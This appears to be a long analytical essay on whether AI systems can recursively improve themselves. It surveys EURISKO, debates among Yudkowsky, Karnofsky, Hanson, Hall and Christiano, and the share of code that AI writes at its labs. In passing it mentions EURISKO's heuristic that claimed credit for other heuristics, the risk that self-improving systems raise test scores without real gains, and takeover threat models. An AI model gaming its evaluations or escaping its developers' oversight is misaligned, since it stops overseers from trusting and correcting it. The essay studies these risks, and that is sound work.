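Lenat also supervised EURISKO. He let it run overnight and went through its work each morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller victory and the program 40. One commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a later LessWrong post, thought Lenat had probably won it himself, using EURISKO as a tool for tedious simulations. Lenat's morning checks resemble the approvals that Yudkowsky wanted, but they would not have stopped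 a takeoff that lasted an hour.

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a proposal on LessWrong, questioned the program's results. Lenat had not released the source code, and as far as the writer knew, nobody had seriously tried to reproduce the results. The introductory paper did not even make clear what the program's main loop did. The writer wondered whether EURISKO was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people, and suggested building an open version to find out.

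There were earlier grounds for this suspicion. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM had not led to the generation of automated super-mathematicians that its first results had seemed to promise. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Yudkowsky himself conceded in 2002 that EURISKO's results might have been "mildly exaggerated".

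He nevertheless opposed the proposal, arguing that a Friendly AI needs precise ways of changing itself, based on a precise theory of intelligence. EURISKO represented the opposite approach of throwing together whatever worked until something became clever enough to take off. He considered EURISKO a first step in that direction, but did not claim it had gone far enough to be dangerous. When someone asked whether the distance from "ooh, cool" to "oh, shit" was really so short, he replied that anything even slightly cooler than previous programs had a noticeable chance of going wrong.

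We now know that EURISKO existed, so at least one commenter in 2009 was wrong to suspect a hoax. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding the files in November 2023 in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running the program on a modern computer. But running it does not reproduce its victories or show how much of the work Lenat did. The absence of a disaster also does not prove that the caution was foolish, since Yudkowsky had called the risk tiny.

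### The problem of false alarms

A rule as cautious as Yudkowsky's is bound to give many false alarms. He accepted this in *Creating Friendly AI*, writing that any particular alert from the counter was almost certainly false as a sign of takeoff. He thought the alerts would be useful anyway, because programmers should probably be watching when a system is changing unusually fast, whatever the cause, and should still be able to recognise it when they come back in the morning.

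This is a good answer as long as responding to an alarm takes little time. A team that loses half a day to one false alarm each month loses between 2 and 3 per cent of its working time. Building the goal structure early takes more work, but a team has to do it only once. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, guessed that making a seed AI Friendly would take 10 per cent of the total effort, with another 10 per cent for self-improvement and 80 per cent for general intelligence. For commercial projects, which had less freedom, he recommended adding each part of the structure only one step before it became necessary.

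In 2009, however, he was asking people not to build the program at all. That request would do much more harm if the alarm were false, and some commenters objected for this reason. One pointed to a 2005 paper by leading experts, in which a simulated monkey learned to operate a light switch and a bell in a playroom five squares by five, and doubted that AI at that level would soon take over the world. Another argued that humanity would eventually die out without better technology, and that fear of unfriendly AI might discourage a researcher who would have learned something crucial by rebuilding EURISKO.

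A reply split this second argument into six conditions and multiplied a guessed probability for each to get about one in 50,000. The result depends heavily on two of the guesses, a 1 per cent chance that the fear would seriously disrupt progress and a 5 per cent chance that the time left for progress was short. Changing these to 20 and 50 per cent gives about one in 250. The danger from a rebuilt EURISKO also depends on several conditions. The program would have to work as Lenat reported, manage without the concepts he entered by hand for each new field, keep finding real improvements, and do all this before anyone stopped it. Both sides warned of human extinction, so the size of the stakes could not settle the matter, and neither had good evidence for its probabilities.

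The argument from ignorance also has no natural stopping point. Nobody can prove that the next slightly better program lacks whatever a takeoff requires, and one commenter remarked that computing itself was a first step toward one. Developers still have to judge which dangers are plausible. If they halt their work for every remote possibility, they will probably start to ignore warnings. Yudkowsky's case is therefore strongest for precautions that take little effort or that become impossible later, such as designing an AI to accept correction before it can resist. It is much weaker as a reason to stop research, because a step that disruptive needs a more specific trigger, like the capability thresholds that some AI companies now use.

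## The objection that programming is not the hard part

The case for watching programming skill assumes that an AI cannot improve itself because it cannot program well enough. Holden Karnofsky doubted this. In emails with Tallinn in May and June 2011, he argued that finding a better way to think is harder than writing code, and that a program cannot easily tell which changes would make it more intelligent. He also thought that a machine able to write an AGI would probably be one already, and that it would be dangerous before it improved itself.

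### Evolution's head start

Karnofsky expected people to build the first AGI by working out how the human brain makes predictions and running the same method on better hardware. The machine would be far more capable than a person, but to go further it would have to improve the method, which he thought was the main challenge. Evolution had found the human method by trial and error over millions of years in the real world, and a machine could not repeat that process. Even a much greater intelligence might therefore fail to find a better method, however well it programmed.

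Tallinn gave four reasons for optimism on 21 June. Human reasoning is a recent product of evolution, so it is probably not very refined. Evolution had to build a computer out of unsuitable materials, in a body with many other jobs to do. It selected for the survival of genes rather than good thinking, as people's many cognitive biases show. Finally, a non-human mind would find easy gains just by having different abilities, such as following extremely long chains of inference.

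Karnofsky agreed that evolution had worked under constraints and had not had long to refine human reasoning. But he thought people would get the other gains themselves by putting a pure form of the human method into a computer. The machine would start with those advantages, and he gave substantial probability both to its being able to improve its method and to its being unable to, at least efficiently. The next day he called this one of his more minor points.

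Tallinn's reasons make it likely that better methods exist, but do not show that a designer could find one without a long series of trials. Easy gains also run out. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, an effect he called the complexity brake. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies this argument to recent models, which are getting much better at each narrow task involved in building a leading AI.

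One weakness of Karnofsky's objection is that it assumes the first AGI will copy the brain. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a LessWrong discussion of the emails, one commenter pointed out that much of the progress in machine prediction had not come from copying people, and that machines were already far better than people at chess and weather forecasting. But developers can test a chess program in game after game and check each forecast against the actual weather. So these examples suggest that developers can do without evolution's method, but not that they can do without trial and error.

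The same commenter thought the question made little difference, since a machine's brain is not limited in size by the human birth canal or in speed to 200 cycles a second. A bigger, faster copy of the human method could be dangerous, but it would not be improving itself in Yampolskiy's strict sense. That would require the system to engineer a faster kind of memory, for example, rather than just buy more of the kind it has.

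The philosopher David Chalmers stated the condition more generally. According to Muehlhauser (2012), he suggested that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if people produce it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A copy of the brain might not meet this condition, but a learning procedure that works better with more data and computing power probably would, at least for a while.

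### Recognising an improvement

On 15 May, Karnofsky raised the problem that a machine with plenty of ideas for changing itself would still have to pick out the good ones. He wrote that people who fully understand the rules of an environment can simulate it and let a program learn by trial and error, so they could build a superhuman chess player without knowing how to win at chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in almost exactly this way in 2017, by playing against itself with only the rules. But Karnofsky thought that general intelligence would require a perfect simulation of the entire real world. Since nobody could build one, he thought, the developers would have to understand and formalise general intelligence themselves before they could tell the program how to evaluate changes to its own code.

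Tallinn never answered this directly. Karnofsky agreed with him that developers would probably use early versions of an AGI to build later ones, but he could not imagine a machine below human level rewriting itself, unaided, until it was smarter than people. Tallinn's later definition of programming included designing algorithms, which presumably involves judging them, but he did not explain how a system would judge them.

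Some kinds of change are easier to judge than others. Suppose an AI proposes a faster routine for sorting lists and a new rule for learning from mistakes. To check the sorting routine, it runs the old and new versions on 10,000 random lists, times both, and confirms that each output contains the same items as the input, in the right order. The check might take a second. The AI does not need to know why the new routine works, and a much less intelligent program could run the same check. The new routine could still be slower on lists that are already nearly in order, but testing a few such lists would reveal that.

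The learning rule determines how much the system adjusts itself after each mistake. To test a new rule, the AI spends a week training two small systems that are identical except that one uses the old rule and the other uses the new one. It then gives both the same kind of exam, with 1,000 questions each. The system with the old rule gets 700 right, and the one with the new rule gets 720. This is weak evidence that the new rule is better, because two equally good systems at this level would differ by 20 or more about one time in three by chance.

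With 100,000 questions and the same percentages, the AI could practically rule out luck, but this would show only that the new system is better at this exam. If the new system is better at arithmetic but worse at planning, its total score depends on how many questions of each kind the exam includes. The result also might not hold for a much larger system trained for months. This one comparison takes a week, and in that time the AI could run its one-second sorting check about 600,000 times.

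Yampolskiy called this problem the "multidimensionality of optimization". An algorithm with a single task improves if it does the same job faster or with fewer errors, but a change to a general intelligence usually trades gains in some areas for losses in others. He asked how anyone should compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. To exceed its own level, a system must also find a way to test abilities it does not have, a problem he considered unsolved. Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, so they may build up over many versions until the system starts to misjudge its own successors. He also cited Hugo de Garis, who asked how a system could evaluate changes to its highest-level parts when it has no higher part to judge them.

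In the 2009 thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a commenter called rwallace went further, claiming that a program could not distinguish its improvements from its bugs. Whether a change is an improvement depends on the world as well as the program, so the program cannot find out by examining its own code. Another commenter replied that the environments we live in are so regular that success at a few tasks predicts success at many others. An AI could measure that success and test each new version on a virtual machine before handing control to it.

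But rwallace saw an infinite regress in this. He argued that the main ability to test in a new version is its ability to create the next one, and the AI can test that only by having it create another version, which must then be tested the same way. His opponent suggested instead giving the new version other programming problems that the old version would find hard to solve but whose answers it could check.

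That is a good reply when checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with sorting. The commenter rwallace was working on such a case. Given an exact specification of an indexing algorithm, a program can look for faster versions and accept only those it can prove meet the specification. But nobody has such a specification for general intelligence, and rwallace noted that nobody could write one for an intuitive user interface, which depends on people.

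Still, Karnofsky and rwallace asked for too much. Developers can make progress without a formal theory of general intelligence, because a rough test is often good enough. Willison (2026) quotes Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, on the company's search for "compute multipliers", which are better ways to use computing power. If a model takes 100 units of computing power to train, a multiplier of four means the company can train an equally intelligent one with 25. The multiplier measures a change to the learning method with a single number, but somebody still has to decide whether the two models are equally intelligent. If the second model matches the first only on the tests the company happened to use, the real multiplier is less than four.

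In a video for investors, Brown also predicted that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would be able to discover multipliers entirely by itself. If he is right, the quality of the tests will matter even more, because a system that tries many more changes will also find more that raise its score without making it more intelligent. EURISKO's heuristic that claimed credit for other heuristics was a change of this kind.

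This is Karnofsky's best objection. It shows that a system's progress depends on how good and how quick its tests are, though not that self-improvement is impossible. Better programming produces more changes to try and helps with building the tests, but it does not determine what the tests should measure.

### A programmer that is already an AGI

On 15 May Karnofsky also wrote that a computer able to write an AGI program better than a human can is probably already an AGI. If so, waiting for an AI to reach this threshold just means waiting for AGI. He repeated the point publicly the following year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), arguing that the relevant abilities would probably arrive with strong AGI or after it. He added that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounds powerful but had not yet led to many explosions in software.

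Tallinn did not dispute this in the emails. Yudkowsky did not address it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* either, because he responded only to Karnofsky's proposal for an AI that gives advice but does not act.

In 2009 the commenter rwallace had similarly argued that any significant AI program is the best that one or more highly skilled programmers could do, so only a program at least as intelligent as they were could improve it substantially. On this view, developers would first have to reach human level by some other route. But people working in limited time seldom produce the best possible program, so a less intelligent program that never gets tired could find faults they had missed. It might soon run out of faults to fix, though, just as an optimising compiler runs out of improvements to make.

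Yampolskiy offers what he calls an attempt at a formal proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He assumes that a system cannot solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into a version that does. The rewriting is then part of the solution, he argues, so the original system could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, he says that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as its product.

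The argument works only if "can solve" covers everything a system might eventually do by any means, including building something better. By that standard, a person who can build a calculator is already as good at arithmetic as the calculator. Rewriting can certainly change what a system can do now and how quickly, which is what matters in practice. So the proof neither rules out self-improvement nor establishes Karnofsky's point.

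Evolution is also a clear case of something that produced general intelligence without having any. Karnofsky could reply that evolution needed millions of years of trials in the real world. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about software, writing that a program could in theory examine every possible piece of code up to some length and choose a provably better one, but that no computer could finish the search in practice. A designer that cannot search blindly has to understand what it is doing, but it is much less obvious that it has to understand everything else. A system might be excellent at inventing learning algorithms, and so able to write an AGI, while being hopeless at conversation or running a business.

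Even if Karnofsky is right that AGI comes first, the threshold is still informative unless the two arrive together. His own argument about evolution describes an AGI that cannot improve its method. If people built such a machine, they would want to know whether it, or a later version, had learned to design better machines. J. S. Hall similarly argues that if people can eventually build an AI equal to a human, that AI could also build its equal, but it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit.

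An AGI might not be especially good at programming. One programmer complained in a forum discussion that people expected even a human-level AI to be brilliant at programming just because it was made of software, as if humans were experts in genetic engineering because they were made of DNA. Yampolskiy makes the same comparison. People have access to their own DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence, let alone how to improve it.

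Someone replied to the programmer that an AI's advantage would come from what computers already do well. With a vast working memory, it could check every line of a program, trace every place that might call a function, and note why each variable exists, tasks that bore or overload people. The programmer answered that the first human-level AI might be a huge neural network with no more working memory than a person, so it would have to make notes too. Such a network would also learn little about its abilities from reading its source code, because most of those abilities would come from training.

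### World-changing power before self-improvement

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that a system clever enough to improve itself could already change the world. On 26 May he wrote that an AGI could easily be intelligent enough to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, but not intelligent enough to make changes that it knew would improve its predictions in every domain. Tallinn had suggested that a developer's easiest next step would be to ask the system for improvements to its own code. Karnofsky replied that he would ask it for weapons and medical advances first. He added that a greedy owner would do the same, and that the first reckless person to turn on such a system would probably win, whether or not it ever modified itself.

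Tallinn responded on 13 June that a system unable to program would be narrow, and that an opponent could attack it and the people relying on it where it was incompetent. He also doubted that such a system could predict a world full of intelligent agents, since predicting people did not seem any simpler to him than programming. He said he knew many people, including himself, who were good at programming and bad at predicting. He thought there was well below a 50 per cent chance that people equipped with narrow AI would prevent AGI from ever arriving. Karnofsky answered that his system need not be narrow. It might be able to work on its own code, but get more done if its owner asked for weapons directly.

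The two kinds of work differ in how easily a system can check the results. Whether a drug cures a disease is a much clearer question than whether a system is more intelligent in general, which favours Karnofsky's view. But the check can be slow, because a drug needs trials on patients and somebody has to build and test a weapon. Karnofsky guessed that a one-week lead would be plenty to build an insurmountable advantage, which is hard to reconcile with his view that evolution's long real-world trials are so difficult to replace.

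Neither of them had evidence about which ability would come first. If Karnofsky was right, an AI's ability to program better than its builders is a poor guide to the danger level, because serious harm could come earlier. That ability could still mark the point at which AI development becomes self-sustaining. A government that had kept dangerous AI weapons under control would face a new problem if the system that designed them began to design its own successors.

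### What the broad definition costs

Tallinn replied to the claim that programming is not the main challenge by defining programming broadly. In one sense, this answers Karnofsky. If "programming" includes inventing learning algorithms and working out which are better, a system that programs better than its builders can improve itself more than they can, almost by definition. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine had protected his argument in a similar way.

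The definition doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the best designer in the world might find only small improvements, or none, if Karnofsky was right about evolution's head start. It is also easy to confuse the two meanings of "programming". In the same email, Tallinn gave "coding" as another name for programming, although people usually mean something much narrower by "coding". Eight days earlier he had called himself and many people he knew good at programming. That was true in the ordinary sense, but nobody in 2011 was good at programming if it included designing an AGI.

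The broad definition makes the threshold much harder to observe. Suppose a laboratory reports that its AI solves every problem in a long coding test faster and with fewer faults than its staff. Anyone can check this by running the test. But the result shows only that the AI is better at coding, and a lack of code may never have been what limited the staff's work.

The laboratory could hold a contest to find out whether the AI is also better at programming in the broad sense. The AI and the staff would each get the same computing power and six months to build a successor, and the better successor would win. The judges would again have to decide what counts as more intelligent. If the AI won, its improved successor would already exist, so the laboratory would have crossed the threshold in the course of testing for it.

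A smaller contest is less risky. The AI and a human expert could each spend a day changing how a small model learns, and an agreed test would determine the winner. Researchers now run roughly this kind of experiment with AI agents. It measures more than coding, because the contestants have to invent changes as well as write them. But someone else has chosen the problem and the test, so an AI could win every round and still be unable to decide what to work on next.

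## The objection that progress comes from many tools and people

While Karnofsky doubted that a machine could find better versions of itself, the economist Robin Hanson argued that any one machine's ability probably matters little, because progress comes from an economy of firms, tools and researchers that use one another's work. A program could program better than its builders and still contribute far less than the rest of the field. Suppose ten people build it, in a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers. If it makes its team ten times as productive, the team does the work of 100 people, about 1 per cent of what everyone else does. To match the others, it would have to make its team about a thousand times as productive, and even that would not be enough if they soon had something similar.

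### Easy gains come first

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about this on the Extropians list in September 1998. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes and answers in *Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson pointed out that people have been making themselves more intelligent for a very long time, largely through social organisation. He thought this history was the best available guide to how an AI would improve.

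Hanson argued that a smarter creature is better at making any given improvement, but people try the big, easy improvements first, so the ones that remain are harder. If each improvement makes a system twice as good at finding the next one, but the next one is twice as hard to find, the pace does not change. He also held that big, easy gains are very rare, and that growth mostly comes from many small ones spread over the whole world economy. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of easy gains in its own design when nothing else had.

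Yudkowsky replied that progress alternates between breakthroughs and bottlenecks. A fundamental breakthrough, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, makes new easy gains available, and slow refinement follows until the next breakthrough. He expected a seed AI to go through a long period in which people added computers and adjusted the code. After that, the AI would improve rapidly if each gain in intelligence enabled the next, and stall if it didn't.

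Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that easy gains run out, but disagreed about how often new ones appear. History supported Hanson's view, at least over the past few thousand years. Yudkowsky's main reason for his view was "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", but nobody had built the program he was describing. He admitted that he was not certain.

### A compiler that compiles itself

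Compilers show how a program can work on itself and still make no progress. A compiler translates the source code that people write into machine code that a computer can run. Suppose programmers write a new compiler whose translations run twice as fast as those of their old one. To get a working copy, they first have to translate its source code with the old compiler, so the copy produces fast programs but is itself slow. It takes ten minutes to translate its own source code.

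The ten-minute run produces a second copy, which does the same job in five minutes. The programmers run the second copy on the same source code, hoping for another gain. They get a third copy identical to the second, because the first two copies follow the same instructions and so produce the same output from the same input. Programmers who build compilers this way often compare the last two copies to check for errors.

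Self-application has produced one gain and then stopped. Yampolskiy's compiler lasted a few rounds longer because each pass started from the previous pass's output. Any further progress comes from the programmers, who save five minutes on every test and so may think of a new optimisation sooner, and who can borrow others from colleagues elsewhere. A program that could invent new optimisations might keep going, but the example shows that a program needs more than access to its own code to keep improving.

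### Hanson's tool company

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company that tries to keep a loop of self-improvement going with people in it. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In Hanson's terms, one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, and if the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set improves quickly for a while. Hanson thought such bursts usually run out soon. He wrote that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

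Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, plans to spend millions on using a promising set of tools to improve one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that its tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains or industry. He added that he would distrust such a company if it talked about return on investment.

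The closest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of computing. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. Six years later, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart understood early and in detail what the most powerful invention of his century could do, and he had a skilled team working on it for years.

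Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, and it didn't come close. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. According to Hanson, its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a single AI or a small team of them to succeed with the same plan.

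A single team that ran out of money is weak evidence about what is possible. But Engelbart's case counts against the idea that a good plan for tools that improve one another is enough to leave everyone else behind. The tools later helped engineers design better computers, but this happened over several decades and in many competing firms, which fits Hanson's view.

Hanson allowed that one project could pull far ahead. He listed conditions that make a lead larger, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that bring in resources for later ones. Leads are smaller when competitors need one another's products, share standards or can copy what works. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced less lopsided results. He thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily, which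 he considered a good sign for the future. He advised anyone who feared that a single competitor would dominate to promote the conditions that keep leads small.

If he is right, a laboratory's secrecy may matter more than how well its system programs. A system that programs slightly better than its builders could give them a large lead if nobody else could copy it. They would gain little of a lead from even a much better system if its methods became public within a month.

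### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the way early wins build up explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the new term, and could not see why AIs would benefit more from early wins than human teams with tools would.

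The fuller answer came on 26 November 2008. *Seq Rerun Engelbart Insufficiently Recursive* summarises it as saying that the mouse made people more productive, but not much better at finding further ways to raise productivity. Engelbart's researchers had better tools in 1970 than in 1962, but they thought up the next tool with the same brains. An AI that found a better way to think could use it to look for the next improvement, because it would have rewritten the part that does the improving. In 1998 Yudkowsky had described humans shaped by evolution as a system A optimised by a system B, and a seed AI as C optimised by C. The 2008 answer applies his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement to tools.

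A commenter on *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, could not believe that computers had made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than they were with 1950s tools, especially at creating better computer tools. If the gain was much larger, the loop that Engelbart wanted did exist, but it ran through an entire industry. The part that does the improving may also have changed. A physicist with algebra and a computer can follow lines of thought that nobody could follow without them, even though the neurons work as they always did.

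Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would be something new, and that past growth rates cannot settle what it would do. But his reply does not show that the new loop would be strong. The self-compiling compiler also rewrites the part that does the improving, yet it stops after one step. To keep going, an AI must repeatedly find changes that help it find more changes, and Hanson's point about easy gains applies to those changes too.

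### Hall's community of machines

J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, reached a conclusion between these two. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether a learning machine can improve itself without limit once it reaches some level of ability. Many of his colleagues called this idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because every system that tried had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Hall took their evidence seriously. Chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and humans do not experience runaway self-improvement either. There is also a general reason to expect a ceiling. To learn quickly, a system has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and the more strongly it does so, the fewer things it can learn and the more easily it gets stuck.

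Hall found the best counterexample in the scientific community. Individual scientists grow old, forget things and become attached to their theories, but science as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn. Alfred Wegener could propose continental drift when most geologists were wrong about the continents. Different people have different biases, so the community eventually finds one that suits the problem. Since people who can build one human-level machine can build many, Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

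The average person might fall just short of the necessary level. Hall put the IQ a research scientist needs at about 140, and noted that roughly 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. He wondered whether a greatly speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would take off. The speed could be considerable. If computers kept improving at their historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. (Hall also had it reading a book in one second, which is too generous, since a book that takes a person five hours would take it 18 seconds.)

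Hall thought it would take a community of human-level AIs, each as capable as a research scientist, before self-improvement could compound without limit. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than people feared. He thought early versions would be full of bugs, and he estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of the day could run a human-level AI. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field.

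That last prediction now looks wrong, because AI systems learned to write useful code well before they reached human level in general. The claim that progress requires a community has held up better, but it supports Hanson's case less than it seems to, because one company could run a thousand AI scientists in its own data centre and have a community without the rest of the world. But copies of one system share its biases and might all miss the same idea, so the company would need AIs that differ from one another as scientists do.

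### Teams and mediocre machines

On a call with Tallinn that the two published, Karnofsky said he expected a human-computer team to surpass human ability in any given field before a computer did so alone. He thought the same applied to the study of intelligence. People with better software would probably develop new ways of thinking about AGI before anyone built one, and these could make the Singularity Institute's work obsolete. Somebody working with a computer might also gain control of a super-powerful technology first. Karnofsky added by email that nearly all useful superhuman programs had come from humans who worked out the right algorithm, with computers helping but not "running the whole show". Tallinn agreed that events could go this way, but still put the probability of a hard takeoff that century in double digits.

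Karnofsky's ordering is almost certainly right, because a team can always let its computer do whatever the computer does better. But the ordering is reassuring only if people keep contributing long enough to use the new tools on the safety problem, which they would have time to do in twenty years but probably not in a month.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this period would last for years. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, started from the idea that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. The discussion in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quotes him applying this idea to self-improvement, saying that systems that improve themselves only moderately well will come before systems that excel at it. Financial incentives support the same conclusion, because if a powerful AI is worth a huge investment, somebody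 six months earlier could have spent half as much on a weaker one and made enormous profits in the meantime.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy he had used in 2006, the nuclear chain reaction, in which going from 0.999 new neutrons per neutron to 1.001 makes a vast difference to the result. He agreed that an almost critical reactor came before the first critical one, but only by an hour. He expected the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement to be about a month, or possibly an hour. He also denied that having 95 per cent of a technology brings even 10 per cent of its effect. For example, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

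The comparison shows that smooth progress in design can lead to a sudden change in behaviour, but not how long this would take. If one round of improvement takes a day, the rate of improvement takes nearly two years to double at a factor of 1.001. Yudkowsky's timescale of a month therefore also requires short rounds, or a factor that soon rises well above one.

Yudkowsky's other main example was the human brain. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our brain design but have not built even part of a spaceship. Christiano had already argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every AI as useful as they can, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky considered this irrelevant because the human case shows that a small change to a brain can make it far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for.

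### The years before a takeoff

Hanson's view implies that, in the years before AI transforms the world, many firms and tools will improve together and leaders will struggle to keep their methods to themselves. Karnofsky's view implies that people working with computers will achieve superhuman results in one field after another, including AI research. Christiano made a measurable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so an extraordinary boom would already be under way before the first one-year doubling was complete.

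Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although it would be slow only by comparison. In Bostrom's scheme, as AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano was less sure than his role in the debate might suggest, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* tends to support his view. It finds no convincing reason to think that a large jump in progress is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare.

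Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was sure weaker systems would come first, and thought some might be impressive or make a lot of money, for instance by translating perfectly for six months. But he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep them from transforming the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes most of a year.

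Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI that helps a little with AI research, so its existence doesn't favor either view. Several years of such help, with growth climbing towards Christiano's 19 per cent, would be strong evidence for his view. Ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky expected it right up to the end and Christiano expected it until the boom.

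## Whether today's systems program better than their developers

AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, so people can check Good's 1951 threshold against real machines. Whether a system has passed it depends on what "programs better than its developers" means. It could mean that the system writes more of the code than they do, that it beats them at assigned coding tasks, or that it would do their whole job better, including choosing what to build and judging whether the result is an improvement. The last meaning is close to Tallinn's broad definition of programming.

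By November 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and Google, according to the companies' own counts. It also beat skilled people at some set tasks, mostly ones where a quick test could score the result. It could not do the developers' whole job, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed that it could.

### Writing most of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code. Google puts its share of AI-written code at 75 per cent.

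Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged to production that are recorded as Claude's. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. The production figure may be slightly too low, because some of Claude's lines are not recorded as its own and because ordinary code generators, not people, produced some of the rest.

People can write as much code as they used to even when Claude writes a high share of the total. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the 800, the engineer wrote the other 160, which is more than their entire daily output two years earlier. In practice people probably wrote far fewer than 160, and one employee had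 written no code for about five months. But the share alone is not enough to tell whether a machine is taking over the engineers' work or adding to it.

The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show whether the code was worth writing. If an engineer's job consisted only of typing lines, a machine that wrote 90 per cent of them would make the engineer ten times as productive. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would actually be less than twice as productive at that share, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value. Anthropic accepts part of this point, calling the eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

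Measured by the share of code they write, machines overtook their builders decades ago. Compilers write nearly all the machine code that computers run, and few programmers ever look at it. Nobody considers the compiler the better programmer, because people decided what the program should do and how. Claude contributes much more than a compiler, since engineers can give it a vaguely described problem and leave it to find the method. But its share of the code would be just as high if they had dictated every function. Share of code would therefore have been a poor threshold, and none of the writers in the earlier debate proposed it.

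The quality of the code is more relevant. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by the middle of 2026, though not all agreed. So even when Claude was already writing more than four-fifths of the code, many of the people who worked with it thought it was only about as good at writing code as they were. The company expected it to become better than them within the year.

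### Doing set tasks better

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI as much as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

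This task, improving a program that produces AI, looks a lot like the ability that people worried about. The results are less informative about real training, though. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect the same gain in practice. Engineers have presumably already found most of the easy gains in the code that trains Claude. The human figure also measures how long a person needs to reach a factor of 4, not how far a team could get in a month. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. In less than a year, Claude went from somewhat below what a person achieves in a working day to far above it.

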